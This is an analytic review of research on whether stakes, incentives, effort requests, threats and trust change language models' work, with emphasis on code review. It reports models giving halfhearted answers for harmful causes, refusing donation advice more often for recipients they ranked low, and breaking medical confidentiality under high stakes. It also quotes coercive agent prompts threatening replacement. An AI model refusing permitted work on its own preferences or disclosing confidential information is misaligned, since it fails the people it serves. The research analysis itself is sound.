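The third control tied winning to a cause that the models' training had probably taught them to avoid, such as bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. The researchers removed outright refusals and compared the remaining texts with texts written for a competition that promised no outcome. The texts written for harmful causes won only 40.5% of the time. The harmful cause appeared in the same place in the prompt as the pandas, in lines about the sponsor that came before an instruction to focus solely on the topic. The effort request and the role came after that instruction, at the very end. The drop in quality under harmful causes makes it unlikely that the models simply ignored the lines about the sponsor.

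It also shows that outcomes can affect quality, since some made the writing worse. A plausible reason is that training against harmful requests can produce halfhearted answers as well as refusals. That would be a learned reaction to a type of request, so there is no reason to expect a good outcome, such as one for pandas, to improve the writing by a similar amount.

The researchers first tested a stronger prompt, which told the model that its professional reputation was at stake and asked for its "absolute best effort". It did not improve scores on GPQA, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics problems) or LiveCodeBench (programming problems). They then devised their own writing tasks and used those on which the prompt did help. This is a sensible way to build a positive control, but it means that 76.8% is not an estimate of what an effort request does on a typical task. For readers interested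 in code, the lack of improvement on LiveCodeBench is at least as relevant as the gain on essays.

### What else was in the effort request

The request for essays began, "Do not produce a default or merely adequate essay." The sentence "This essay is extremely important!" came next, followed by a demand for maximum care and effort and a statement that the goal was to maximize quality. The prompt therefore combined a request for effort with a claim about importance. The claim doesn't specify what depends on the essay, but it is close to what many users write to convey the stakes. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from that claim. Testing the sentence about importance alone, and the rest of the request without it, would have settled this with little extra work.

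There is some indirect evidence that the importance claim was not the main cause of the improvement. The promise of a thousand lives saved did not help, though it should have if models wrote better whenever more depended on the result. This argument is suggestive at best, because a model might have learned to respond to the words "extremely important" but not to consequences whose importance it has to judge for itself.

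The win rate also makes the gain in quality look more certain than it is, because the judges may have partly rewarded length. They tended to prefer the longer text in a pair, and the effort request lengthened postmortems by about 66 words, essays by 17 and grant abstracts by 14. When the cause was harmful, the texts were shorter and won less often.

Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The example prompt limited essays to between 250 and 400 words, and essays had the highest win rate even though they grew by only 17 words. Zhou and Ackerman also had a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate specific qualities of the texts without showing it which prompt had produced each one. After they adjusted for length, the effort request still made action items in postmortems more concrete, arguments in essays deeper, and translations more fluent.

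However, all of these ratings came from language models, and the effort request also changed the essays' style. Essays written with the request contained about ten more rare words per thousand, and the judges tended to prefer texts with rarer words. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of language models as judges, found that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of model alignment. A model told to produce its strongest essay may write a showier one, and the judges may prefer it for that reason.

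This would be a bigger problem in code review than in essay writing. A judge who finds a persuasive essay more convincing has measured something relevant, but a more polished security report may still miss the same flaw. None of the four writing tasks contained planted errors for the models to find, so the 76.8% doesn't measure recall or false positives. Postmortems come closest to testing error detection because they analyze a technical failure, but the judges compared the quality of the analysis and had no list of faults to check it against.

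### Stakes against no stakes

The main experiment tests whether it matters which outcome is at stake by comparing high-ranked outcomes with low-ranked ones. Both outcomes can be good, as with saving 60 pandas and saving one cobra, so this comparison would not detect a model writing better for any good cause than for none. A user deciding whether to mention stakes at all needs a comparison between prompts with stakes and prompts without them.

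Zhou and Ackerman compared texts written for an outcome with texts written for a competition that had no sponsor and no promised outcome. The win rate did not rise with the outcome's utility, and they conclude that even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better writing than a prompt with nothing at stake. That conclusion depends on the win rates staying near 50%, as they report, because a flat trend alone would also fit a model that puts slightly more effort into any good cause. The prompt with no outcome still described a competition to be won, so it was not a completely plain request.

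The study also included smaller checks on tasks with objective answers. On LiveCodeBench, where a program either passes its tests or fails, the models solved 57.74% of the problems on the first attempt when promised an outcome the models had ranked high, 59.46% with one they had ranked low and 57.32% with no incentive. The score was highest with the low-ranked outcome, but the differences are small enough to be noise. This is the study's most direct evidence about code, although it covers writing programs rather than finding faults in them.

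Prompts promising high-ranked outcomes won 48.6% of the time (45.7% to 51.4%) against the prompt that served as the starting point for the effort request. That prompt promised money for a children's hospital, so the comparison does not test stakes against no stakes. But the effort request easily beat the same hospital prompt, which shows that the models had room to improve and that promising high-ranked outcomes did not produce that improvement.

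A commenter on the researchers' post objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The reply was that harmful causes in the same prompts did change the writing, and that when the models reasoned before answering, they seldom expressed suspicion and more often took the scenario at face value. The second point is stronger, because a model trained to avoid such requests might write badly for a bioweapons sponsor whether or not it believes the sponsor exists. Still, nobody has tested these models with promises they had good reason to believe, as the students in Nairobi did.

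The study also measured only the quality of the finished texts, not the effort behind them. The researchers switched reasoning off in the main experiments. When they repeated the essay task with reasoning on, preferred outcomes still did not improve the essays. The models might have thought for longer when 1,000 lives were at stake, but any extra thinking did not improve the essays enough for the judges to notice.

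### Donations and reading questions

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, reached a similar result with a different method. They asked five unnamed leading models to compare 72 possible donation recipients by their impact on the world. The models then answered yes-or-no questions about short passages from a test called BoolQ. The user claimed to be in an online competition with a $1,000 prize, called the answer "really important to me" and promised to donate the money to one of the 72 recipients.

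Two models answered more accurately when the money would go to a recipient they preferred, one tended to do the opposite, and two showed no clear pattern. The effects were tiny even in the model with the strongest correlation, where accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A difference this small was detectable only because the test was so large, and it would hardly matter to a user.

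Slama and colleagues included two controls that test the effect of stakes more directly. One was the question alone, and the other said, "I need to get this right to win the money to support my family." On the smaller of two sets of questions, two models did better with a named recipient than under either control, while two others did no better or slightly worse. The researchers suggest that naming a recipient may sometimes increase reasoning effort, but they kept reasoning to a minimum and did not measure it. Any gain over the bare question could also have come from parts of the competition story other than the donation.

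The researchers then tested longer tasks in which the models could run programs and search the web. GAIA contains general research questions, and Cybench contains security puzzles that require breaking into a system to find hidden text. Neither showed a significant difference between the five most preferred and the five least preferred recipients. Cybench is the closest of these tests to vulnerability detection, but its result is weak evidence. The researchers used only 16 puzzles, chosen because models usually solved them, and ran each model 400 times for each group of recipients. They could easily have missed a gap of less than about five percentage points.

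The same preferences strongly affected donation advice. When a user asked which of two recipients deserved a donation, all five models recommended the ones they had ranked highly, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. They also refused to give this advice more often when it concerned recipients they had ranked low. The recommendations are not very surprising, since asking who should get the money is nearly the same as asking who does the most good. The refusals are more interesting because nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing.

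Preferences can also affect which work a model picks. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Revealed Preferences* that 20 models had stable preferences among tasks, such as favoring technical jobs over real estate, even when they had to carry out the task they chose. These preferences seem to influence what a model recommends, refuses or chooses much more than how well it does a task.

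A model's choices can differ from its stated preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions about their preferences to predict how they would play the last round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would win. A researcher who wants to motivate a model with money therefore can't safely rely on what it says about money.

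### Instructions and incentives

An instruction changes what the task requires. If a user writes that a merely adequate essay won't do, an adequate essay no longer meets the request. An incentive leaves the request unchanged and adds a reason to meet it well. People need reasons because effort takes time and energy, and a student may sensibly decide that a small bonus isn't worth it. Training teaches a model to produce answers that satisfy requests, so it makes sense that a more demanding request gets better writing. It is much less clear why training would teach a model to argue better for bike lanes when a good essay would help pandas.

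Zhou and Ackerman's study best supports the conclusion that a model can respond to a request for better work without responding to what the work will bring about. They did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost, and they allow that other tasks or preferences could give a different result. Their claim that preferences found through pairwise choices are "likely not a safety concern" goes further than the evidence. Slama and colleagues found that similar preferences shaped advice and refusals, and biased advice can do harm even if the quality of the writing doesn't change.

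In a code review prompt, a statement of the stakes can also act as an instruction. A warning that a missed bug will expose customers' data implies that missed flaws are worse than false alarms, and the model can act on that implication without giving the customers any weight. The panda prompts contained no such hint, since the pandas and the cobra both called for the same winning essay. Their failure therefore doesn't show that a breach warning will fail, but it does suggest that if the warning works, a direct instruction to look for security flaws might work just as well. An experiment could test this by comparing the two with a third prompt, in which something equally serious depends on the review but nothing indicates what kind of mistake to look for.

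## Reasoning length, caution and disclosure when the stakes are high

Someone who warns a model about a breach presumably hopes it will spend longer thinking and checking. No study appears to have isolated the effect of a stakes statement on reasoning tokens in current models. Kumar and Dobariya counted tokens under a threat, but the threat also included a demand for an instant answer. Zhou and Ackerman judged only finished texts. The closest experiment rewarded a model for caution without telling it what depended on the answer.

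### Praise for caution

In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, arithmetic and calendar problems, such as converting a number to another base or finding the weekday of a date. In one prompt they praised hedging when the model was unsure, and in the other they praised confident, concise answers. The model answered 24 times under each prompt at medium effort and 24 times at high effort.

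| | Praise for caution | Praise for competence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at medium effort | 15 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Correct at high effort | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Answers with hedging words | 12.5% to 16.7% | 4.2% |
| Confident errors | 4 | 8 |

Responses to the prompt that praised caution had about 546 more characters of reasoning, or roughly 90 words, than responses to the prompt that asked for concise answers. At high effort, they also included three more correct answers, but this difference of 12.5 percentage points is about the size of its standard error, so it is weak evidence that the extra reasoning helped. The experiment had no neutral prompt, so the request for concise answers may have shortened the reasoning, rather than praise for caution lengthening it.

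The drop in confident errors is also less reassuring than it looks. Ahmed and colleagues counted an error as confident if the model didn't refuse and used no word such as "might" or "probably". A model could therefore halve its confident errors by adding "probably" to half of them. They report that when the prompt praised caution, every reply contained only an answer, so the hedging words seem to have been in the reasoning, where a user might never see them.

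Other prompts in the study lengthened the reasoning more. When the researchers told the model to show its steps and said they would review its reasoning, it wrote over 1,000 more characters than when they asked for only a brief answer. Accuracy fell by 4 points at medium effort and rose by 8 at high effort. In a small test of code repair, an exam-like prompt at high effort made the model follow the required output format more often, but its repairs were no more likely to pass automatic content checks, which only matched text patterns and never ran the code.

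These results all come from one small model without tools. They show that wording can change the length and tone of reasoning, but give little reason to think that the longer reasoning contained more checking.

### Requests for thought and effort settings

Asking a model directly to think harder has a modest effect in the best available measurements. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested several such prompts on reasoning models and reported results for the best one, which DeepSeek uses for maximum effort. It added 10–15% more tokens on average, with similar or slightly better accuracy. The paper also found that models reason less when a question comes with a long input. The prompt lengthened reasoning by a similar proportion in that case, so it did not make up the shortfall. This could matter in security reviews, where the relevant function often sits inside a lot of other code.

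The effect looks larger in *Think harder*, an informal test by the software vendor Raindrop. The test used only three easy math problems and didn't report accuracy, so its results are just an illustration. Raindrop added "Think hard about this problem. Be thorough and check your work carefully." to the prompt. On GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort, this raised reasoning tokens about as much as switching to high effort did. On Claude Opus 5 at low effort, it raised total tokens from 424 to 704, but only 12 of the extra 280 were reasoning tokens, so the rest must have gone into the visible answer.

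Effort settings usually have a stronger effect than stated stakes. *HireWatch* (2026), a study of whether models comply with US employment law, measured the thinking text of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at two settings. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a computer chip, cites DeepSeek's own figures for one of its models.

| Change | Model | Unit | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think hard" at low effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning tokens | 60 | 114 | Raindrop |
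| Setting from low to high | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning tokens | 60 | 113 | Raindrop |
| "Think hard" at low effort | Claude Opus 5 | Reasoning tokens | 42 | 54 | Raindrop |
| Setting from low to high | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Characters of thinking | 908 | 2,954 | *HireWatch* |
| Setting from 25 to 100 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Tokens per math answer | 4,600 | 11,400 | *Exstill* |

The rows can't be used to rank the models, because they come from different tasks and effort settings differ between providers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) warns that even the lightest settings don't trigger comparable amounts of computation across providers.

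A model may also respond to a topic in the prompt without responding to the details. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, found that telling Qwen3-14B how many tokens it could use shortened its typical reasoning by 12–17%, but the size of the limit hardly mattered. On GPQA Diamond, the median length was about 3,740 tokens with a limit of 512 and 3,925 with a limit of 16,384. If stakes statements work in a similar way, which nobody seems to have tested, a model might think a little longer whenever a prompt mentions consequences, whether the consequence is a data breach or a typo on a poster.

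### When longer reasoning helps

More thinking can improve answers. According to *Exstill*, increasing the DeepSeek model's effort from 25 to 100 raised its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, and the model used about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

The gains from higher reasoning effort depend heavily on the task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared low and high effort in GPT-OSS-20B on 160 problems. Overall accuracy was similar, at 82.5% and 86.3%, but accuracy on the third of problems that people found hardest rose from 53.8% to 69.2%. The easiest third showed no such advantage. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found no significant change from higher effort on two tests of reasoning about what other people know and believe.

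In *SpecProbe* (2025), a model wrote conditions that should hold after a function runs, making ten attempts at each task. When the researchers ranked the attempts by reasoning length, quality first rose with length and then fell. In one case, the model reasoned for 4,315 tokens, repeatedly contradicted itself and produced a wrong condition, although a comment in the code described the correct behavior. The researchers did not set the length of each attempt, so confusion may have caused the long reasoning, rather than the reverse.

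Carlon and colleagues separated the effect of thinking longer from the effect of finishing. They let the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b finish answering a question at low or medium effort. They then cut off a high-effort attempt at the same question after the same number of tokens and made the model choose an answer. The completed attempts were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. Most of the low-effort attempts' advantage at 512 tokens came from finishing sooner. High-effort attempts could reach higher final accuracy when allowed to finish.

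So a developer who selects high effort but sets a tight token limit may get worse answers than at low effort. Asking for brevity can help when the limit is tight. When the researchers asked Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritize giving a usable answer early, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro at a 512-token limit rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was one point, which could be chance.

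The same study shows that the content of the reasoning matters. Replacing a model's partial reasoning with equally long reasoning from another question lowered accuracy by about 18 points. A warning that only led the model to add unrelated sentences about responsibility would lengthen its reasoning without the accuracy benefit of relevant reasoning.

An effort setting can also change whether a model reasons at all. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 18 dilemmas, each with two options and no right answer. They posed each dilemma 40 times at each of five effort levels and asked for a single letter. The model reasoned in none of the 720 trials at the lowest level and in 157 of 720 (21.8%) at the highest.

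Won and colleagues tested whether this extra reasoning reduced position bias, the habit of choosing the same letter even after the options have swapped places. It did not, and choices were about equally decisive at every level. But even at the lowest reasoning level, only one of the 18 dilemmas showed the bias, so the sweep doesn't show that reasoning fails to correct it.

An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, had more room to improve. It favored the same letter in 11 of the 18 dilemmas through a subscription coding client, in 7 through Anthropic's API, and in 4 with reasoning enabled at maximum effort. The larger drop came from changing the client, before the researchers enabled reasoning, so extra thinking can explain only part of the improvement. A completely undecided model would favor the same letter in about six of the 18 by chance.

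### An internal direction for high stakes

A stakes statement can change how carefully a model works only if the model registers it. Researchers can look for signs of this in the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes a prompt.

In Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, the method is simple enough to write down. They ran 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts through Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and recorded the activations at a middle layer. They then averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

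v = average(high-stakes activations) − average(low-stakes activations)

The result, v, is a direction in the space of activations. While the model answers a new prompt, the researchers replace its activations h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. They used strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and subtracted v instead of adding it when they wanted to make the stakes seem lower.

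Suppose a layer produced only two numbers. If the high-stakes average is (5, 1) and the low-stakes average is (2, 3), then v is (3, −2). If the researchers add half of v to a trivial question's activations of (2, 4), they get (3.5, 3). Real layers produce thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

Adding the direction to low-stakes prompts made the model more hesitant, and it used more disclaimers and words such as "carefully". Subtracting it from high-stakes prompts made answers more confident and directive. Larger values of α had stronger effects.

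The printed examples make it hard to call this better judgment. When someone asked whether to go for a 20-minute walk or do some stretching, the model with the direction added advised them to consider their long-term financial goals before buying a laptop. Investment questions made up a fifth of the study's main dataset and were probably among the high-stakes prompts, so the direction may represent money as well as importance. The reverse example, about quitting a job, is also puzzling because the model's unmodified answer is about an abusive relationship. Cahyono and Subramanian did not measure accuracy. Their result suggests that a model doing a security review could sound more worried about `set_name` without noticing the missing byte.

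A probe is a small program that takes a model's activations as input without changing them. Here, it learns from labeled examples to estimate the probability that a conversation is high-stakes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trains several kinds of probe on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation, and the researchers combine probes with monitors that need more. Even a perfect probe would show only that the activations contain information about the stakes, not that this information affects how much the model checks.

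### Caution when more money is involved

There is better evidence that stakes affect what current models choose. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs. They increased the gamble's average payoff from $10 to $10 million while keeping the ratio between the two payoffs the same. The largest gamble paid either $5 million or $15 million.

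Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the average payoff for certainty when the stakes were $10, and about 15% when they were $10 million. They would therefore have taken a sure $9 million over the largest gamble. The share rose from about 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It hardly changed for two smaller or older open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick.

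In another version, models played for points and were told what their final score would determine, such as extra computing power for an AI or money for a person. Their choices were compared with the choices they made when the score had no consequence. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them toward the safe option. Eight of the nine models responded to at least one consequence. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to none, although it had become more cautious as the dollar amounts grew, so a model that responds to one kind of stakes may not respond to another.

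These results fit the earlier finding that preferences affect a model's choices more than the quality of its work. They don't show that the model checks more carefully, because the prompt supplies every payoff and probability. A model can choose the safe option for $10 million after the same amount of thought as for $10. In code review, the equivalent of choosing the safe option more often would be a greater willingness to flag a doubtful function.

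### Disclosure when the consequences look minor

Reviewers can also fail by not reporting a problem they have noticed. *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) studied a related failure with scenarios about honesty, confidentiality and autonomy in medicine, law, finance and national security. It based the correct action on professional rules, such as a doctor's duty to be open with patients.

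The scenarios came in low-stakes and high-stakes versions. Matching them is difficult because severity sometimes changes the rule itself. A doctor may have to break confidentiality to prevent serious harm, for example, so a model that behaves differently in a severe case could be right. The researchers therefore kept both versions on the same side of any such threshold so that the correct action stayed the same. They collected ten answers per scenario from each of 12 models, and three language models judged whether each answer matched the rule. An answer scored 1 if it matched, 0.5 if it partly matched or hedged, and 0 if it didn't match.

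Models scored 93.7% on average in high-stakes scenarios and 83.4% in low-stakes ones. Switching the model's role from decision-maker to adviser, or leaving the profession unnamed, changed the score by only about one point.

The effect varied widely around the average. Across 144 combinations of twelve models, four professions and three values, the high-stakes score was more than 20 points above the low-stakes score in 38 and more than 20 points below it in five. The widest gap was in medical honesty, where Llama 3.1 70B followed the rule 100% of the time when the omitted information had serious consequences and 8.8% of the time when the consequences looked minor. Several other models were also much less likely to tell the patient when the stakes seemed low.

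High stakes had the opposite effect on medical confidentiality. The correct action in both versions was to keep the information private, but 10 of the 12 models did so less reliably at high stakes. Gemma 3 27B's rate fell from 92.5% to 30.0%. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi explain both results by suggesting that models disclose more as the consequences look more severe, whether the rule requires disclosure or forbids it.

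The pattern resembles a change in the threshold for reporting faults. The high-stakes models would have seemed more ethical if every scenario had been about honesty, much as an alarming prompt seems to improve a reviewer when every test function is faulty. The confidentiality scenarios show the drawback of disclosing more readily.

Some of the large gaps in the study are less trustworthy than others. On confidentiality about classified or institutional information in national security, models scored 88.2% at high stakes and 9.9% at low stakes when the three judges' ratings were combined. But the ratings from one judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, showed almost no difference (75.0% against 75.6%). The overall gap is more robust, ranging from 9.2 to 11.3 points depending on which judge the researchers used. The researchers also tested all three judges as models in the study, although they hid which model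 had written each answer. No practicing professionals checked the rules or scenarios.

The stakes in this study are part of the situation rather than a remark about how much the answer matters. Still, the study suggests how a breach warning could help without any extra checking. A model might detect that `set_name` writes one byte too far, treat this as too minor to mention, and report that the function is fine. If the user has mentioned a breach, the model might include the extra byte in its answer. That would improve the answer, but the same prompt could also lead the model to include incorrect observations.

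### Recognizing stakes, sounding careful and checking

A stakes statement can affect a model without making it check for errors. A probe might show that the model represents the danger in a prompt even though its answer doesn't change. If the answer does change, the model might only have added "carefully" and recommended an audit. To check `set_name`, the model has to count the bytes or run a test, and it can do either without expressing concern.

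Longer reasoning doesn't prove that the model did this work. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that adding a hint about the answer barely changed the number of reasoning steps but lowered the share that affected the answer from 5.0% to 1.4%. For open models, the deep-thinking ratio from *Think Deep, Not Just Long* may be a better guide than length, since it correlated strongly with accuracy on four difficult math and science benchmarks.

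The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run on an open model. Researchers could give it the same faulty and sound functions each time, adding either a warning about a security breach, an equally long sentence about something unimportant, or a plain request for effort. They could use a probe to check whether the model recognized the high stakes, and compare reasoning tokens, recall and false positives across the prompts. This would show whether the model can recognize the stakes and reason for longer without getting better at telling faulty functions from sound ones.

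## Pressure, threats and trust in instructions to coding agents

Programming gives models more ways to use extra effort than multiple-choice questions do. Some developers now routinely threaten their coding agents, which are language models that can open a software project's files, trace a bug through them and change the code.

Two papers tested how pressure affects models on programming tasks. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) counted errors in code that models wrote. *Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) counted the problems that a coding agent reported in existing code, and concluded that trust works and threats do not.

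### Seven ways to ask for code

Deaconu and colleagues based their prompts on a list from organizational psychology of 11 tactics that people use to influence each other at work. They left out four that make little sense in a single request to a model, such as offering to help with the task. For each of the other seven, they wrote a prompt that covered all four behaviors used to identify the tactic in a standard questionnaire.

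| Tactic | What the prompt does |
|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives reasons why the task matters |
| Exchange | Promises credit and a place as the reference solution |
| Inspirational appeal | Describes a chance to do something worthwhile for others |
| Ingratiation | Praises the model's skill |
| Personal appeal | Asks for a favor as a friend |
| Legitimating | Cites official policy and a formal agreement |
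| Pressure | Gives an order, announces surveillance and threatens consequences |

The pressure prompt begins, "I am not asking you; you must complete this task I prepared for you." It then says the user will be watching and threatens "very negative consequences for you" unless the work meets "the highest possible standard". A second version replaces the watching with a review of the finished work. The neutral prompt only asks for a solution.

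The researchers adapted each prompt to two benchmarks. LiveCodeBench contains short competition problems, and SWE-bench Verified contains real bug reports from Python projects, which the model has to resolve by writing patches. For the bug reports, the rational persuasion prompt opens with "The following task is critical for ensuring system stability and functionality", which is a stakes statement. For the competition problems, the prompt offers full credit for a program that passes the tests, which is closer to an incentive.

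The experiment used five open models: three Llama models from Meta, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and Qwen 3 32B with its reasoning switched off. The reasoning model answered each task once per prompt, and the others answered three times. With nine prompts, this produced 123,435 programs for the 1,055 competition problems and 56,745 patches for 485 bug reports. The models had no tools, so they could not test a program or open another file before answering.

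### Small losses under pressure

A program counted as correct if it passed every test. The researchers measured security with Bandit, which scans Python code for risky patterns using fixed rules. The table below gives their results. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that a factor explains after setting aside the variation explained by other factors, and Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

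| Measure | Effect of wording overall | Pressure compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, LiveCodeBench | p = 0.001, partial eta squared 0.015 | Lower, d up to 0.25 |
| Low-severity security warnings, LiveCodeBench | p < 0.001, partial eta squared 0.02 | More, d up to 0.30 |
| Correctness, SWE-bench Verified | p = 0.45 | No significant difference |
| Low-severity security warnings, SWE-bench Verified | p = 0.60 | No significant difference |
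| Lines of code, SWE-bench Verified | p = 0.13 | More, d = 0.21 |

On the competition problems, both pressure prompts did worse than the neutral prompt on correctness and on security warnings. None of the other tactics significantly improved correctness on either benchmark, including the rational persuasion prompt, which told the models that system stability depended on the patch. People seem to respond differently to rational persuasion. Deaconu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 49 samples in which it was associated with better work, and pressure with worse.

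The size of the loss in correctness is unclear because the reported effect size (a d of 0.25) and p-value (0.002) seem inconsistent. If a model solves half the problems, a d of 0.25 corresponds to a loss of about 12 percentage points. The researchers based their significance tests on only one run, but that run contains about 5,000 programs per prompt. With that many, a d of 0.25 would be more than 12 times its standard error, and the p-value would be far smaller than 0.002. After correction for multiple comparisons, a p-value of 0.002 fits a d of about 0.08, or a loss of about 4 points. The d of 0.25 may come from a single model or level of difficulty.

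Deaconu and colleagues don't give a separate effect size for pressure in each model. They report that the effect of wording on correctness varied with the combination of model and difficulty on LiveCodeBench, so the average may include models that pressure didn't affect. The choice of model mattered more than the wording, with a partial eta squared of 0.11 for correctness on the bug reports. Their account of security by model is inconsistent, because they report in the results that Llama 4 produced especially many warnings on LiveCodeBench but list it in the discussion among the best models on security.

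The security result is also less serious than it sounds. The analysis covers only low-severity warnings, and short competition programs have no customer data to expose. One of Bandit's low-severity rules flags every `assert` statement, which stops the program if a condition fails. If a model responded to the demand for high standards by adding such checks, its code would get more warnings because the model was being careful. The published results don't break the warnings down by rule, so we can't tell whether this happened.

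The null result on the bug reports is weak evidence too. Measurements on that benchmark differed between runs by about 27% on average, compared with about 1% on LiveCodeBench, and the tests again used only one run. The security comparison also left out every patch that failed its tests, and carelessness may show most in those patches.

### Why pressure might hurt

Deaconu and colleagues suggest that coercive language makes models answer faster and less deliberately. But they didn't measure reasoning tokens, and four of the five models did no separate reasoning. Programs for the competition problems were no shorter under pressure, and patches were longer. The researchers also say the pressure prompts emphasize urgency, and they advise developers to avoid urgent wording. But neither prompt mentions a deadline, so the study didn't test the effect of wording such as "I need this by noon."

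Changing a prompt's wording can also change the code a model writes without changing its effort. *The Invisible Lottery*, which reports 46,535 controlled experiments on 11 programming tasks, found that incidental words in a prompt can affect which algorithm a model chooses, even when all the resulting programs pass the same tests. If pressure leads a model to choose a riskier algorithm, its code could be less correct even with the same effort.

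The two example programs in Deaconu and colleagues' paper fit this explanation. Llama 3.1 wrote both to remove listed words from a string, without overlaps, so that as few characters as possible are left over. The program written under the neutral prompt tracked the number of leftover characters at each position. The one written under pressure tracked only whether words could cover the string up to that position, which is unsuitable for this problem.

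The researchers call the neutral program correct, but as printed it has a bug as well. Working through both programs by hand gives these results:

| String | Words | Right answer | Neutral program | Pressure program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | abc | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| abcd | abc, cd | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, the best solution uses "abc" and leaves the "d". The neutral program tries leaving a character over only when no word ends there. Since "cd" ends at the last position, it uses "cd" and leaves two characters. The pressure program happens to get this case right but fails when the whole string is a single word. It is probably still the worse program, because it fails on a simpler input, but two programs can't show what caused the difference. The neutral program has a full description and clear comments throughout and is still wrong, so tidy comments are no evidence of correctness.

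### The threat prompt and its rival

WUJI, an independent researcher, studied prompts like *pua*, a set of instructions for coding agents that programmers share on GitHub. "PUA" originally stood for "pick-up artist", and in Chinese internet slang it now means emotional manipulation, including by employers. When an agent keeps failing, the instructions tell it that a neighboring agent solved the problem in one try, give it a poor performance rating and finally warn it that other models can replace it. According to WUJI, the project had over 13,000 stars.

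WUJI wrote a competing prompt called NoPUA, which tells the agent that it is capable and trusted, and quotes the *Dao De Jing*. The paper reports two studies comparing NoPUA with other prompts. In both, Claude Sonnet 4 worked on nine scenarios taken from real bugs in a Python system of about 3,000 lines. Six scenarios described a symptom and asked for the cause, and three asked for a review of part of the code.

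WUJI's main measure was the number of "hidden issues", meaning problems that the task description did not mention. Problems that the description did mention were "surface issues". WUJI also counted investigation steps, such as reading a file or tracing how data moves through the program.

### Fifty-one hidden issues out of 33

Study 1 compared the trust prompt with a plain request, with one session per scenario. The trust prompt raised the number of steps from 23 to 42 and the number of hidden issues found from 32 to 51, while the total number of issues found fell from 39 to 33. WUJI calls this a shift from breadth to depth.

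These counts can't all be right, because the paper defines total issues as surface and hidden issues together, and 33 total issues can't include 51 hidden ones. "Total" may instead mean surface issues, as the paper's abstract suggests. In that case, the agent reported more issues overall with the trust prompt (84) than with the plain prompt (71).

The statistical test also has an error. WUJI used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired results by size and adds up the ranks that favor one side. Nine differences in the same direction give 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45, the value reported for hidden issues. But in scenario 6 both prompts led to five hidden issues, so there are only eight differences and the highest possible sum is 36. The corrected two-sided p-value is about 0.008 instead of the reported 0.002. The mistake suggests that nobody checked the test against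 the table, but the result is still significant.

WUJI also uses Scenario 6 as its case study of deeper investigation, reporting that the trust-prompted agent found five hidden issues that the plain agent missed. If the table is also correct, the plain agent found five other hidden issues, so Scenario 6 is an odd choice for showing that the plain agent investigated less deeply.

The project's documentation, copied in GitPedia's *Nopua* (2026), gives a different account of what appears to be the same study. It names the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and reports that the number of hidden issues found doubled, from 25 to 51, but the scenario counts below that claim add up to 31 and 51, an increase of 65%. The documentation also claims that a "fear-driven agent" missed all 51 issues, although study 1 tested no threats.

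Even if the counts were consistent, they could be biased. The paper acknowledges that WUJI designed the scenarios, wrote the trust prompt, ran the experiment and decided which issues counted as hidden. A second person could have scored the reports with little effort, without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

The more serious problem is that WUJI reports no check that the hidden issues were real. Suppose an agent reviews `set_name`, opens `save`, and flags a missing log message, an unclear variable name and a theoretical race between two users. Those could count as three hidden issues even if none is a fault. A higher count could therefore reflect better detection or just a greater willingness to flag. WUJI reports that the agent verified its work in one of the nine scenarios with the trust prompt and in none without it.

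### Threats in five runs

Study 2 added a threat prompt. WUJI ran all nine scenarios five times under each of three prompts, for a total of 135 sessions. The threat prompt told the agent to exhaust all options and included the lines "Asking = weakness. Passive = fired." and "Deliver excellence or be replaced." The table gives the average for a run of nine scenarios.

| | Plain prompt | Threats | Trust prompt |
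|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation steps | 27.6 | 30.8 | 48.0 |
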